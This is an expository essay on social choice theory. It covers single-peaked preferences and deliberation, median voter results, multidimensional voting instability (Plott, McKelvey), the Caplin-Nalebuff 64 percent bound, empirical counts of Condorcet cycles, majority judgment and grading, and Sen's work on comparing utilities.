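One voter with an unusual ranking is enough to violate Black's condition, so a large electorate will probably never meet it. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) therefore measures how close groups come, using the largest share of people whose rankings are all single-peaked on one ordering of the options. Condorcet's profile scores two-thirds, because any two of its three rankings are single-peaked on a common ordering. If nobody is indifferent, the lowest possible score with k options is 2ᵏ⁻¹/k!, which is two-thirds for three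 options, one-third for four and two-fifteenths for five.

A score below 1 does not guarantee a Condorcet winner. However, List and colleagues generated a million random profiles over three options and found that profiles with higher scores had a Condorcet winner more often.

Their data on real people came from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public answers questions, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues with three to five options each, among them electricity supply in Texas, the Australian head of state and the future of the British monarchy. List and colleagues grouped the issues by *salience*, meaning how much public attention they had already received. These are the average scores:

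| Salience | Issues | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |

The average rise over all thirteen issues was 0.101. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The high-salience issues had only three options each, which raises their minimum score and leaves less room for improvement, but the pattern remained after a rough correction for this.

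Agreement on the best option rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues suggest that discussion can lead people to see the options in the same terms. For example, people may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind power is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between, and still disagree about which to build.

They also divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The average rise was 0.147 among the better informed and 0.052 among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed to the rise. But nobody assigned people to learn more or less, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The evidence that the discussion itself mattered is better. In New Haven, half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed it second, and in each half most or all of the rise came around the time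 they discussed it.

It is less clear how much this helps majority rule. Nine of the thirteen issues concerned Texas electricity, and all thirteen had a Condorcet winner before anyone deliberated, even one on which fewer than a quarter of the rankings fitted a common line. Deliberation therefore had no missing winner to supply, though it changed which option won on eight issues. The results support the claim that discussion often moves preferences towards Black's condition, but they provide little evidence of how often it prevents a cycle.

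Discussion may also create intransitive group preferences instead of removing them. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated groups whose members revise their rankings in response to one another, and this tended to happen when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

Riker doubted the will of the people, but in 1982 he accepted that discussion could give voters a common view of the political dimension. He expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without having received much attention. This seems right, though their results are less reassuring about the questions that dominate national politics.

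### What an unbeaten option is worth

Black's theorem shows that no other budget can win a majority against 25. But the club can choose 25 only if somebody proposes it. Suppose the budget will be 0 unless the members agree on something else, and the chairman lets them vote only on 45. If each member prefers whichever budget is closer to the one they want, the members who want 25, 30 and 90 prefer 45 to 0, so 45 passes by three to two. Miller therefore expects the median outcome only where nobody controls the agenda.

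*The Median Voter Model* (Congleton 2002) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The weak claim is that the median voter is always on the winning side, as she is when 45 beats 0. The strong claim is that she always gets the policy she likes best. The chairman's vote is consistent with the weak claim but shows that the strong one is false.

Nor does the median always do the most good when the stakes are unequal. Suppose each point of distance from a member's ideal point costs her £1, except that it costs the member who wants 90 £4. Raising the budget from 25 to 35 would cost each of the first three members £10, leave the member who wants 30 no worse off, and save the last member £40. She could pay the three members £12 each and still be £4 better off. Congleton makes the general point that such unrealized gains may exist at the median voter's ideal policy. The vote is three to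 one for 25 whether the last member's loss is £1 a point or £4. (If everyone's loss per point is the same, the median does have a good claim to minimize the total, but that comes from the extra assumption and not from Black's theorem.)

The median is the middle person's choice, which may be far from the middle of the scale. List and colleagues describe it as an attractive compromise, and Congleton calls median policies moderate "essentially by definition". In the club, 25 looks like a compromise. But if three members wanted 0 and the other two wanted 90 and 100, the median would be 0, and the majority would get everything it wanted while the minority got nothing.

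### From committees to parties

Black's theorem is about people voting on options, not on candidates or parties. The idea that politicians converge on the median comes from Anthony Downs, who in 1957 developed remarks made by the economist Harold Hotelling in 1929. The two results are easy to confuse because both are called the "median voter theorem".

Suppose two candidates for club treasurer promise budgets of 20 and 40, and members vote for the nearer promise. The first candidate wins by three votes to one, with one member indifferent. The second could win by moving to 28, which attracts the members who want 25, 30 and 90. The first could then win again by moving to 26. Until both candidates promise 25, at least one of them can gain by moving closer to it.

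Besides single-peaked preferences, this argument requires two candidates who care only about winning and can change position freely, and it requires every member to vote. For the median voter to get what she wants, the winner must also keep the promise that won the election.

*Beyond the Median Voter* (2024) recounts that Downs predicted parties would stay apart if voters formed two distant camps. A party that moved to the centre might lose supporters at its own end of the scale, who might not vote. He feared revolt if one party kept winning, and chaos if the two alternated in office. Black's theorem still holds for such an electorate if everyone votes. For example, if five people want 0, 5, 50, 95 and 100, 50 beats every other option.

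The number of candidates can matter too. *Replicating Electoral Success* (2024) replaces Downs's calculating politicians with candidates who copy previous winners' positions. If voters are spread evenly along the line and candidates' starting positions are distributed symmetrically, positions converge on the centre with two, three or four candidates per election, but not with five or more.

Recent evidence from real campaigns partly supports Downs. In *Keep Your Enemies Closer*, Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues (2025) studied the websites of candidates for the US House of Representatives from 2002 to 2016 and French election manifestos from 1958 to 2022. They found that candidates moved towards the centre, in both ideology and the complexity of their language, between the primary or first round and the final vote. To test whether opponents caused this, they compared races where a particular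 rival narrowly qualified for the final vote with races where that rival narrowly missed it. Candidates moved towards the rivals who had qualified.

According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, French candidates moved left or right to counter their opponent, while American candidates rarely moved towards their opponent's ideology and mostly adjusted the complexity of their language. So competition pulls candidates in the direction Downs predicted, but this doesn't show that they reach the median, and major parties in many democracies remain well apart.

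Winning candidates may also not carry out their platforms. Congleton thought in 2002 that the median voter model had a very good record of explaining public spending, but he cited studies by Randall Holcombe and Bruno Frey that found significant policy differences between direct and representative democracy. If representatives reliably carried out the median voter's wishes, those differences should not exist.

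## What happens when people disagree about more than one thing?

Black's theorem needs options that lie on a line, and many decisions involve more than one issue at once. Suppose three people divide 100 units of money among themselves by majority vote, and each cares only about her own share. They consider three proposals:

| Proposal | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
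| X | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Y beats X because persons 2 and 3 get more from it. Z beats Y because persons 1 and 3 get more, and X beats Z because persons 1 and 2 get more. The majorities form a Condorcet cycle, even though everyone wants only more money. As with Condorcet's profile, no arrangement of X, Y and Z on a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

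Every division loses to some other division, because the other two people can outvote anyone who gets a share and split it between themselves. For example, the equal split loses to (50, 50, 0), which loses to (60, 0, 40). The options have two dimensions, because two of the shares can vary and the third is whatever is left. So going from one dimension to two can leave a group without a Condorcet winner.

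### A balance that rarely holds

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when there is an option that no other can beat by majority vote, even though people disagree about more than one thing. Suppose the club now sets two budgets, one for repairs and one for events, and each member prefers whichever pair of figures lies closer to her own on a graph. With the repairs figure first, the pairs the five members want are (50, 50), (20, 50), (90, 50), (50, 10) and (50, 70).

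In this example, (50, 50) beats every other proposal. The two members who want 20 and 90 for repairs lie on opposite sides of it, so any change that one of them prefers is worse for the other. The same is true of the two who want 10 and 70 for events. A rival proposal can therefore win at most one vote from each pair, and the member who wants (50, 50) votes against it, so it loses by at least three to two.

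Miller states Plott's condition for an odd number of people who prefer options closer to their ideal points, where no two people share an ideal point. For an option to be unbeaten, it must be one person's ideal point, and the others must pair off so that the two people in each pair are on opposite sides of it, on a straight line through it. On a single scale this is easy, because anyone to the left of the median is directly opposite anyone to the right. On a plane, people can disagree with the central person in any direction, and each of them needs a partner in exactly the opposite direction.

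A small change in one member's preference is enough to upset the balance. If the member who wants (20, 50) decides she wants (20, 60) instead, then (51, 55) beats (50, 50) by three votes to two, because she and the members who want (90, 50) and (50, 70) all prefer it.

Miller uses *median lines* to explain why the condition is so strict. A median line is a straight line with no more than half the people on either side. If an option lies off a median line, moving it straight towards the line brings it closer to everyone on the line or beyond it, and with an odd number of people they are a majority. An unbeaten option must therefore lie on every median line. There is one median line for each direction, and they almost never all meet at one point.

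### From anywhere to anywhere

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if people judge by distance and every option can be beaten by another, some sequence of majority votes leads from any option to any other, however far from the middle. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any pair of options under much weaker assumptions. People's preferences have to be continuous, and no two people's preferences may coincide locally.

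Three people are enough to see how such a path works. Suppose they want (40, 40), (60, 40) and (40, 60). Draw a straight line through any two of their ideal points. Every option off the line has a mirror image on the other side, which is exactly as far from both of those people. A proposal slightly closer to the line than the mirror image is therefore better for both, and it wins by two votes to one. Repeating this with different pairs gives the following path:

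| Option | Distance from person 1 | Distance from person 2 | Distance from person 3 | Who voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 45) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Starting point |
| (54, 54) | 19.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | Persons 2 and 3 |
| (54, 27) | 19.1 | 14.3 | 35.8 | Persons 1 and 2 |
| (72, 45) | 32.4 | 13.0 | 35.3 | Persons 2 and 3 |
| (9, 45) | 31.4 | 51.2 | 34.4 | Persons 1 and 3 |
| (54, 90) | 51.9 | 50.4 | 33.1 | Persons 2 and 3 |

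In each vote the two winners gain a little and the loser usually loses a lot. After five votes all three people are worse off than at the start, and they would all vote to go back to (45, 45), which completes a cycle. If they kept moving outwards instead, they would eventually be so far out that any given target could beat their current position. A path can therefore end anywhere, which is why McKelvey concluded that agendas can reach even options that everybody likes less than some alternative.

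This would give a chairman who chooses the order of votes complete control only if he knew everyone's preferences. The others would also have to vote each time for whichever of the two options they liked better, without looking ahead to later votes.

Each vote can also move the outcome only a limited distance further from the centre. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Under Plott's condition, all the lines meet and the yolk shrinks to a point. If the yolk has radius r, a winning proposal can be at most 2r further from the yolk's centre than the option it defeats. The three people in the example have a yolk with a radius of about 5.9, so no vote can move them outwards by more than about 12. When the yolk is small compared with the distance to be covered, the chairman needs many votes, and the proposals have to jump back and forth across the space,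 which the others would probably notice.

Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, used the yolk to show that it is much easier to steer a group towards the centre than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end in the central area. Miller gives another reason. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. All the uncovered options lie within 4r of the yolk's centre, and theoretical work on party competition, coalition-building and several kinds of committee voting predicts that the outcome will be one of them. So although McKelvey's theorem shows that majority preferences alone don't determine a result, it predicts committees' decisions poorly.

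### One median at a time

A group can avoid this instability by voting only on proposals that change one issue at a time. If people prefer outcomes closer to their own ideal, the group ends up at the median on every issue. Such a point always exists, and no proposal that changes only one issue can beat it.

In the three-person example, the figures are 40, 60 and 40 for repairs and 40, 40 and 60 for events, so the result is (40, 40), person 1's ideal point. Persons 2 and 3 both prefer (50, 50), but no one can propose it under this procedure because it changes both budgets.

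The result also depends on how the question is divided into issues. Suppose the same three people vote first on the total of the two budgets and then on the difference between them. Their preferred totals are 80, 100 and 100, with a median of 100. Their preferred differences, repairs minus events, are 0, 20 and −20, with a median of 0. The outcome is now (50, 50), although nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever chooses the issues therefore has some of the power that the procedure was supposed to take from the chairman.

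With three issues, choosing the median on each one can leave everyone worse off than choosing the mean. Suppose three neighbours have to set spending on lighting, trees and benches, and each wants 1 unit for a different project and nothing for the other two. Their ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each project has two opponents, so every median is 0 and the group chooses (0, 0, 0), which is at distance 1 from each ideal point. The mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its distance from each ideal point is the square root of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or about 0.82, so all three neighbours prefer the mean.

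The separate medians therefore violate unanimity, the condition on Arrow's list that people are least willing to give up. This violation can't happen with two issues and an odd number of people who judge by distance. For any rival proposal, a majority on each issue wants either no change from the median or a change in the opposite direction. Two majorities always share at least one member, and she opposes the proposal on both issues. Three majorities need not have a member in common. Among the neighbours, persons 2 and 3 oppose lighting, persons 1 and 3 oppose trees, and persons 1 and 2 oppose benches, so no one opposes all three.

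If people judge options by distance from their ideal points, the mean avoids this defect in any number of dimensions. It has the smallest possible sum of squared distances to those points, so no other option can be closer to everyone. The separate medians still have defenders, mostly because they hold up well when people answer strategically.

### How badly can the mean lose?

No rival can be unanimously preferred to the mean, but a majority may still prefer one. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, limit the size of that majority. Their theorem concerns the *mean voter*, a possibly imaginary person whose characteristics are the average of everyone's. If people differ only in their ideal points and judge options by their distance from those points, the mean voter's favourite is the mean of the ideal points. Under two conditions, no rival can win more than about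 63.2 percent of the votes against that favourite (the exact limit is 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718). So if a proposal needs 64 percent to replace the existing choice, no proposal can replace the mean voter's favourite.

One condition is about preferences. For any two options, a flat boundary must separate the people who prefer one from the people who prefer the other. On a plane this boundary is a straight line. More formally, a person with characteristics a₁, …, aₙ must value option x at

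a₁t₁(x) + … + aₙtₙ(x) + t₀(x),

where the functions t are the same for everybody and people differ only in the weights. Judging by distance fits this form, and the boundary then lies halfway between the two options.

The other condition is about how people's characteristics are distributed. There must be enough people for a density f to describe them, where f measures how concentrated they are around each point. For the 64 percent result, this density should be *log-concave*, which means that for any two points a and b, the density halfway between them is at least the square root of f(a) × f(b). Roughly, the middle can't be empty if there are people on both sides of it. A bell curve satisfies this, and so does an even spread over a region without dents or holes.

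The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions because of how each vote divides people. If a rival runs against the mean voter's choice, the first condition implies that the rival's supporters all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the mean lies on the other. To count them, one only needs to know each person's position along a line at right angles to the boundary. Caplin and Nalebuff use a theorem by András Prékopa and Christer Borell to show that the distribution on this line is log-concave too. Even for a vote on a hundred issues, one therefore only has to work out how much of a log-concave population on a single line can lie on one side of its mean.

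The worst case is an exponential distribution, with a crowd at one end and a tail that thins out steadily towards the other. Exactly 1 − 1/e of such a population lies below the mean, and a figure just below the mean wins nearly all of those votes. Without the long tail the bound is lower. If people are evenly spread over a region without dents in n dimensions, the largest possible vote against the mean is 1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ:

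| Dimensions | Largest possible vote against the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 61.4% |
| No limit | 63.2% |

With one dimension the figure is 50 percent because the mean and median of an even spread are the same.

A 64 percent rule also protects options other than the mean voter's, so a group that starts somewhere worse may stay there even though 63 percent of its members want to move. Miller notes more generally that requiring larger majorities increases the number of unbeaten options and can end in gridlock.

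### When opinion is polarised

The theorem gives no guarantee if people form distant camps, because too few of them are in the middle. Suppose 70 percent of a population want a budget near 0 and 30 percent want one near 100. The mean is about 30, and 70 percent would rather have 0, which is more than the 64 percent needed to defeat the mean. With camps of 90 and 10 percent, the mean is about 10, and 90 percent vote against it. If the camps are equal, the mean is 50, which is nobody's first choice, but it survives because neither camp reaches 64 percent.

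A population divided into two camps can still satisfy the log-concavity condition. If each camp follows a bell curve with the same spread, the condition holds as long as the centres of the camps are no more than two standard deviations apart. The camps then overlap so much that a graph of the whole population has a single peak.

The theorem also does not apply to some small groups. For the three people dividing money, the mean of their ideal points is the equal split, but two of the three, or 67 percent, can gain by taking the third person's share. Similarly, if ten people divide money equally, nine of them can gain by taking the tenth person's share. Crès and Ünver (2005) describe a worst case in which the majority needed for stability rises towards unanimity as the number of issues grows.

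A few ideological dimensions link candidates' positions on many issues, so candidates don't usually offer every possible combination of policies. Crès and Ünver also modelled this situation, drawing the links at random. As the number of issues grew without limit, the mean voter's choice almost surely became unbeaten under ordinary majority rule, even in the worst case. This is a result about a model, but it suggests that elections between a few parties could be much more stable than votes on every conceivable policy.

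### How often is there no Condorcet winner?

Theoretical work on cycles, such as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020), often assumes that voters fill in their ballots at random. With three voters, three options and no ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, equally likely sets of ballots. Twelve of these produce Condorcet cycles, so the chance of having no Condorcet winner is 5.6 percent.

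With three options and a very large electorate that ranks them at random, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 8.8 percent. Option A beats B half the time and beats C half the time. Because a voter who ranks A first helps it in both contests, the two margins are correlated. The correlation is 1/3, so A wins both contests with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304. B and C have the same chance, and at most one option can win both of its contests, so the chance that there is a Condorcet winner is three times this, or 91.2 percent. With four options, a large random electorate has no Condorcet winner 17.5 percent of the time, and with five, about a quarter of the time.

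Real ballots produce far fewer failures than this. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in three collections of ranked elections and one of internet polls:

| Ballots | Number of elections | With a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 | 100% |
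| Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows, less than 1 percent, had no Condorcet winner. The US elections averaged five candidates and the Scottish ones seven, so random ballots would have left hundreds of elections without a Condorcet winner. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) found a similar rate in the United States, where 419 of 421 elections had a Condorcet winner, although the two collections probably overlap.

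Both US exceptions were close. In the 2021 city council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, where about 10,000 people voted, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had put Arab above Worlobah instead of below her, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes, so 24 voters could have removed the cycle by switching their order of those two candidates.

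Even when there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate can lose the election. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, voters preferred Nick Begich to each of his two rivals, but he had the fewest first choices. The election used an instant runoff, which eliminates the last-placed candidate and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. Begich was therefore eliminated first, and Mary Peltola won.

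These collections come from places and organisations that had already chosen ranked ballots (the US set includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association), so they are not a random sample of collective decisions. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats at once. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, accept the criticism that voters and candidates might have behaved differently under another voting rule. They also estimate that about 35 percent of voters mark only one candidate. Such a ballot doesn't show how the voter would rank the others, so complete rankings might contain cycles that the counts miss, or lack some that they include.

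The internet polls are a useful contrast because people used them for all sorts of choices. But the polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 ballots, so many of the polls without one may have had ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) partly separates ties from cycles. It covers sets of rankings from many sources, including Formula 1 races and the Tour de France. In 86 percent of these sets, one option beat all the others, and in another 8 percent, some option was unbeaten but tied with a rival. For rankings of cities, the figures were 37 and 28 percent, and in the remaining third or so, every city lost to another.

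Surveys let researchers study elections that did not use ranked ballots. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used national surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 people had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and looked for cycles. They found none in the 212 parliamentary elections and one among the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for groups of voters that the survey had under-represented. To allow for chance in who was surveyed, they also redrew each sample 10,000 times, and in most elections no redrawn sample contained a cycle.

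Barbaro and Kurella conclude that the paradox has "virtually no empirical relevance" in national elections. The evidence is strong but has some gaps. Most US presidential elections are missing because respondents rated only two candidates, and treating each country as one district hides what happens in individual constituencies. They also cite earlier studies that found probable cycles in the Danish election of 1994 and the US election of 2016. Another study they cite, by Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis, found that in most of 196 parliamentary elections, no party strictly beat all the others, though every election had at least one unbeaten party. This points to ties at the top, so a clear Condorcet winner may be less common than the absence of cycles suggests.

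Voters don't all think along one dimension. When Barbaro and Kurella analysed the ratings statistically, they needed two dimensions to describe 34 percent of the elections and three for another 49 percent. Few people rank a centrist party last, though, and this seems to be what prevents cycles. For the Dutch election of 2017, for example, Barbaro and Kurella compared the conservative VVD, the green party GroenLinks and the centrist D66. About 80 percent of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three, and fewer than 20 percent put D66 last. D66 was the Condorcet winner, though it had won only 12 percent of the vote.

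The margins in that survey were tiny, with D66 ahead of the VVD by 342 to 327 and the VVD ahead of GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Even so, a slightly different sample would probably not have produced a cycle. The simplest way to get one is to reverse both results together by adding respondents who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, but only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking. Most other additions would either work against a cycle or reverse only one of the two results.

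This is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, which assumes that people can propose any policy. An election offers only a few candidates or parties, each with a fixed bundle of policies, and it is hard to construct a cycle of majority votes from so few options. A legislature that can amend every line of a budget is much closer to the theorem's assumption. When the vote is simply over how to divide a sum of money, for every proposal there is another that a majority prefers.

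## Do ratings and strengths of preference escape the impossibility?

Barbaro and Kurella turned people's ratings into rankings before looking for cycles. Arrow's framework requires the same step, so ratings of 10 and 9 for two parties count the same as ratings of 10 and 0.

Arrow deliberately left out strengths of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it made no sense to add one person's *utility*, a number for how good an option is for her or how much she wants it, to another's. He thought that even if we could measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, we could not tell how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's. He therefore concluded that a rule had no use for this information.

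People can give a rule more information than a ranking by grading the options or by putting numbers on how much they want each one. Grades add less than these numbers do, because they need not indicate how large the differences between options are.

### Ranking options by their median grade

Suppose everyone grades every option as terrible, poor, acceptable or good, and the group ranks the options by their median grades. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, built a voting method on this idea and argued that it avoids Arrow's impossibility. Checking this requires restating Arrow's five conditions for lists of grades instead of rankings. Ranking by median grade meets all five restated conditions when the number of people is odd and at least three.

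Unrestricted domain now requires a result for every possible list of grades, and the median provides one because any odd number of grades has a middle one. Social ordering holds because the medians are grades and grades have a fixed order, so ranking by median cannot produce a cycle.

The median grade satisfies weak Pareto. Suppose five people all grade A above B, and B's median is acceptable. At least three of them must have graded B acceptable or better. Those three graded A higher than B, so they graded A good, and A's median is good. The same argument works for any odd number of people and any scale.

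Non-dictatorship holds because the other voters can outvote any one person. If one person grades A good and B poor while everyone else grades A poor and B good, B has the higher median grade and ranks above A.

Independence now requires the group's order of A and B to depend only on the grades people give to A and B. Median grading satisfies this, because each median comes from one option's own grades. But the restated condition is weaker than Arrow's, as these grades show:

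| | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Good | Acceptable |
| Person 2 | Good | Terrible |
| Person 3 | Terrible | Good |
| Median | Good | Acceptable |

A ranks above B. If person 2 lowers her grade for A from good to poor, A's median falls to poor and B overtakes it. Yet she still prefers A to B, so nobody's ranking has changed. Arrow's original condition forbids this reversal, but the restated one allows it because a grade for A has changed. Arrow's theorem about rankings therefore still holds, and median grading avoids the impossibility by using information that rankings omit. Ranking by the mean grade does the same if the grades are numbers.

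The restated condition also protects a group from spoilers only if people would give a candidate the same grade whoever else was standing. Balinski and Laraki expect that they would. In the 2002 French presidential election, left-wing voters would have hated to see Jacques Chirac beat Lionel Jospin but were delighted when he beat Jean-Marie Le Pen. Balinski and Laraki think these voters would probably have graded Chirac acceptable or poor against either opponent. But some voters may always give the top grade to the best candidate available, and then a candidate's withdrawal can still change the order of the others.

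With only a few possible grades, many options will have the same median. Balinski and Laraki's full method, which they call *majority judgment*, breaks such ties by removing one median grade from each option and comparing the medians of what is left, repeating this until the medians differ. When an even number of grades remains, the median is the lower of the two middle ones. Suppose five judges give one wine the grades excellent, very good, good, good and average, and give another very good, good, good, average and average. Both medians are good. After one "good" is removed from each, the median is good for the first wine and average for the second, so the first ranks higher. Two options stay tied only if they received exactly the same set of grades.

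Balinski and Laraki tested the method at a wine competition near Bordeaux in June 2006, where 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, assessed 1,247 wines. An early evaluation found that the method distinguished the wines well, but 97 percent of the grades fell on only three of the five levels, so the evaluator recommended a longer scale.

Arrow came to take grading seriously late in his life. In October 2012 he discussed his theorem in an interview with the Center for Election Science, a group that campaigns for approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they approve of. Arrow described a system in which voters sort candidates into three or four classes, from very good to bad. He said that this system was "not included in my theorem" and that it "changes the nature of voting", and he was inclined to think it was probably the best.

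### When the same grade means different things

Balinski and Laraki insist that judges must share a common language of grades. They prove that if only the order of a judge's grades is meaningful, no method of the kind they study can produce meaningful final grades. They present this result as a return of Arrow's impossibility.

Morreau argues in *Grading in Groups* (2016) that people can use the same grades and still lack a common language, because they mean different things by them. He imagines two job candidates, Jack and Jill, who have each taken two tests. One grader, Mr Easy, gives a B for scores as low as 60 percent. Another, Ms Measly, requires at least 85 percent for a B and may give a D for a score as high as 65.

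| | Jack | Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Easy's test | 63%, grade B | 89%, grade B |
| Ms Measly's test | 88%, grade B | 64%, grade D |
| Mean score | 75.5% | 76.5% |

Jack has better grades than Jill but a lower mean score. An employer who saw only the grades would choose Jack without knowing that Jill's mean score was higher.

Morreau calls a grading rule *sound* if its rankings are certain to agree with the result of combining the graders' underlying opinions by some chosen method. Whether a rule is sound depends on what we know about the graders' thresholds. He gives an example of a sound rule for two graders known to use the same thresholds. But if each grader might have any thresholds, the grades carry no more information than rankings.

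In the earlier example, Person 2 could grade A differently without changing her opinion of it. Suppose she privately thinks A is worth 70 out of 100 and B is worth 20. If she calls anything from 60 upwards good and anything below 30 terrible, she will grade A good and B terrible. If she instead reserves "good" for 90 and above, and "acceptable" for 80 and above, she will grade A poor and B still terrible. That change in A's grade was enough to reverse the group's order of A and B.

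Morreau's theorem applies when there are at least three options that people might rank in any order, and nothing is known about anyone's thresholds. It covers grading rules that always compare every pair of options, respect unanimous grades and have no dictator. If the chosen method of combining opinions satisfies independence, no such grading rule can be sound, because one could use a sound rule and that method to construct a ranking rule that met all of Arrow's conditions, which is impossible. The proof assumes that there are infinitely many degrees of merit, with no highest or lowest. Morreau admits that this is psychologically unrealistic, but expects that weaker assumptions would do.

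Median grading still meets Arrow's restated conditions, whatever people's thresholds are. But the theorem means there is no guarantee that a group that ranks A above B on the grades really thinks better of A. This seems to me the right way to describe the dispute, because it explains how both sides can be correct.

The theorem covers the extreme case in which nothing is known about thresholds, but groups can often know something about them. An examination board can publish the score needed for each grade, and a research council can train its panel on sample proposals. Nobody can train an electorate like this, and Morreau doubts that voters in countries as diverse as India or the United States mean the same thing by "excellent" or "fair". But he also suggests that strict and lenient graders might cancel out in a large group. In 2016 he knew of no study of how often differing thresholds mislead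 people in practice.

Differing thresholds can even help. *Supergrading*, a later paper by Morreau, proposes a method that uses them to tell more options apart. For example, Mr Easy gives a B to both a 70 and a 90, but Ms Measly gives them different grades.

### Adding up utilities

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 by giving each person i a utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a number to every option. The numbers may contain arbitrary choices, as temperatures do when someone picks Celsius or Fahrenheit. Sen therefore required the group's ranking to stay the same whenever the numbers change in a way that makes no real difference. Which changes those are depends on what the numbers mean:

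| What the numbers mean | Changes that must not affect the group's ranking |
|---|---|
| Only each person's order | Each Uᵢ goes through any increasing function, which may differ between people |
| Sizes of differences, but only within each person | Uᵢ becomes aᵢ + bᵢUᵢ, where each person has her own aᵢ and positive bᵢ |
| Sizes of differences, comparable between people | Uᵢ becomes aᵢ + bUᵢ, where everyone has the same positive b |
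| Levels, comparable between people | Every Uᵢ goes through the same increasing function |

The first row is Arrow's assumption. The second adds cardinal information, but that alone doesn't make a sum of utilities meaningful. Suppose person 1's utility is 3 for A and 1 for B, and person 2's is 0 for A and 1 for B. A wins by 3 to 2. But if nothing links the two people's scales, person 2's numbers could just as well be 0 and 10, and B would win by 11 to 3.

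Sen proved that this problem extends beyond sums. Even with cardinal utilities, no rule meets Arrow's conditions unless we can compare utilities between people. This is because, under independence, a rule that compares A and B can use only each person's utilities for those two options. If each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, those two numbers show only which is larger. For example, halving person 1's utilities and adding 98.5 turns 3 and 1 into 100 and 99, which must count as the same information. Cardinal information appears only with a third option, when we can say, for example, that the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, but independence rules out using C.

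A group that gives up independence can use this information. It might rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then add the results. Suppose a third option, C, has utility −7 for person 1 and 0.5 for person 2. On the new scales, A gets 1 + 0 = 1 and B gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. If C's utility is instead 2 for person 1 and −9 for person 2, A gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and B gets 0 + 1 = 1. Changing only C's utilities has reversed the order of A and B. The method also gives the same range to someone who barely cares about the decision as to someone whose livelihood depends on it.

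If the group keeps independence, it needs some way to compare utility between people, and the kind of comparison depends on the rule. The next table compares the sum of utilities with a simple version of John Rawls's difference principle, which ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person.

| Utilities | Total for A | Total for B | Lowest for A | Lowest for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
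| Person 2's multiplied by 10 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 added to person 2's | 103 | 102 | 3 | 1 |
| Square root of everyone's | 1.73 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Adding 100 to person 2's utilities raises both totals equally, so A still has the higher one. We can therefore compare options by their total or mean utility without knowing who is better off than whom, but we do need a common unit, so that a gain of 1 counts equally for each person.

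The worst-off rule puts B first. Taking the square root of everyone's utilities leaves that ranking unchanged because it preserves the order of all the numbers, but adding 100 to person 2's utilities changes it because person 1 then becomes the worst off. The rule therefore requires utility levels that can be compared between people. Ranking by median requires this too, since a middle grade is meaningful only if one person's "good" is above another's "acceptable".

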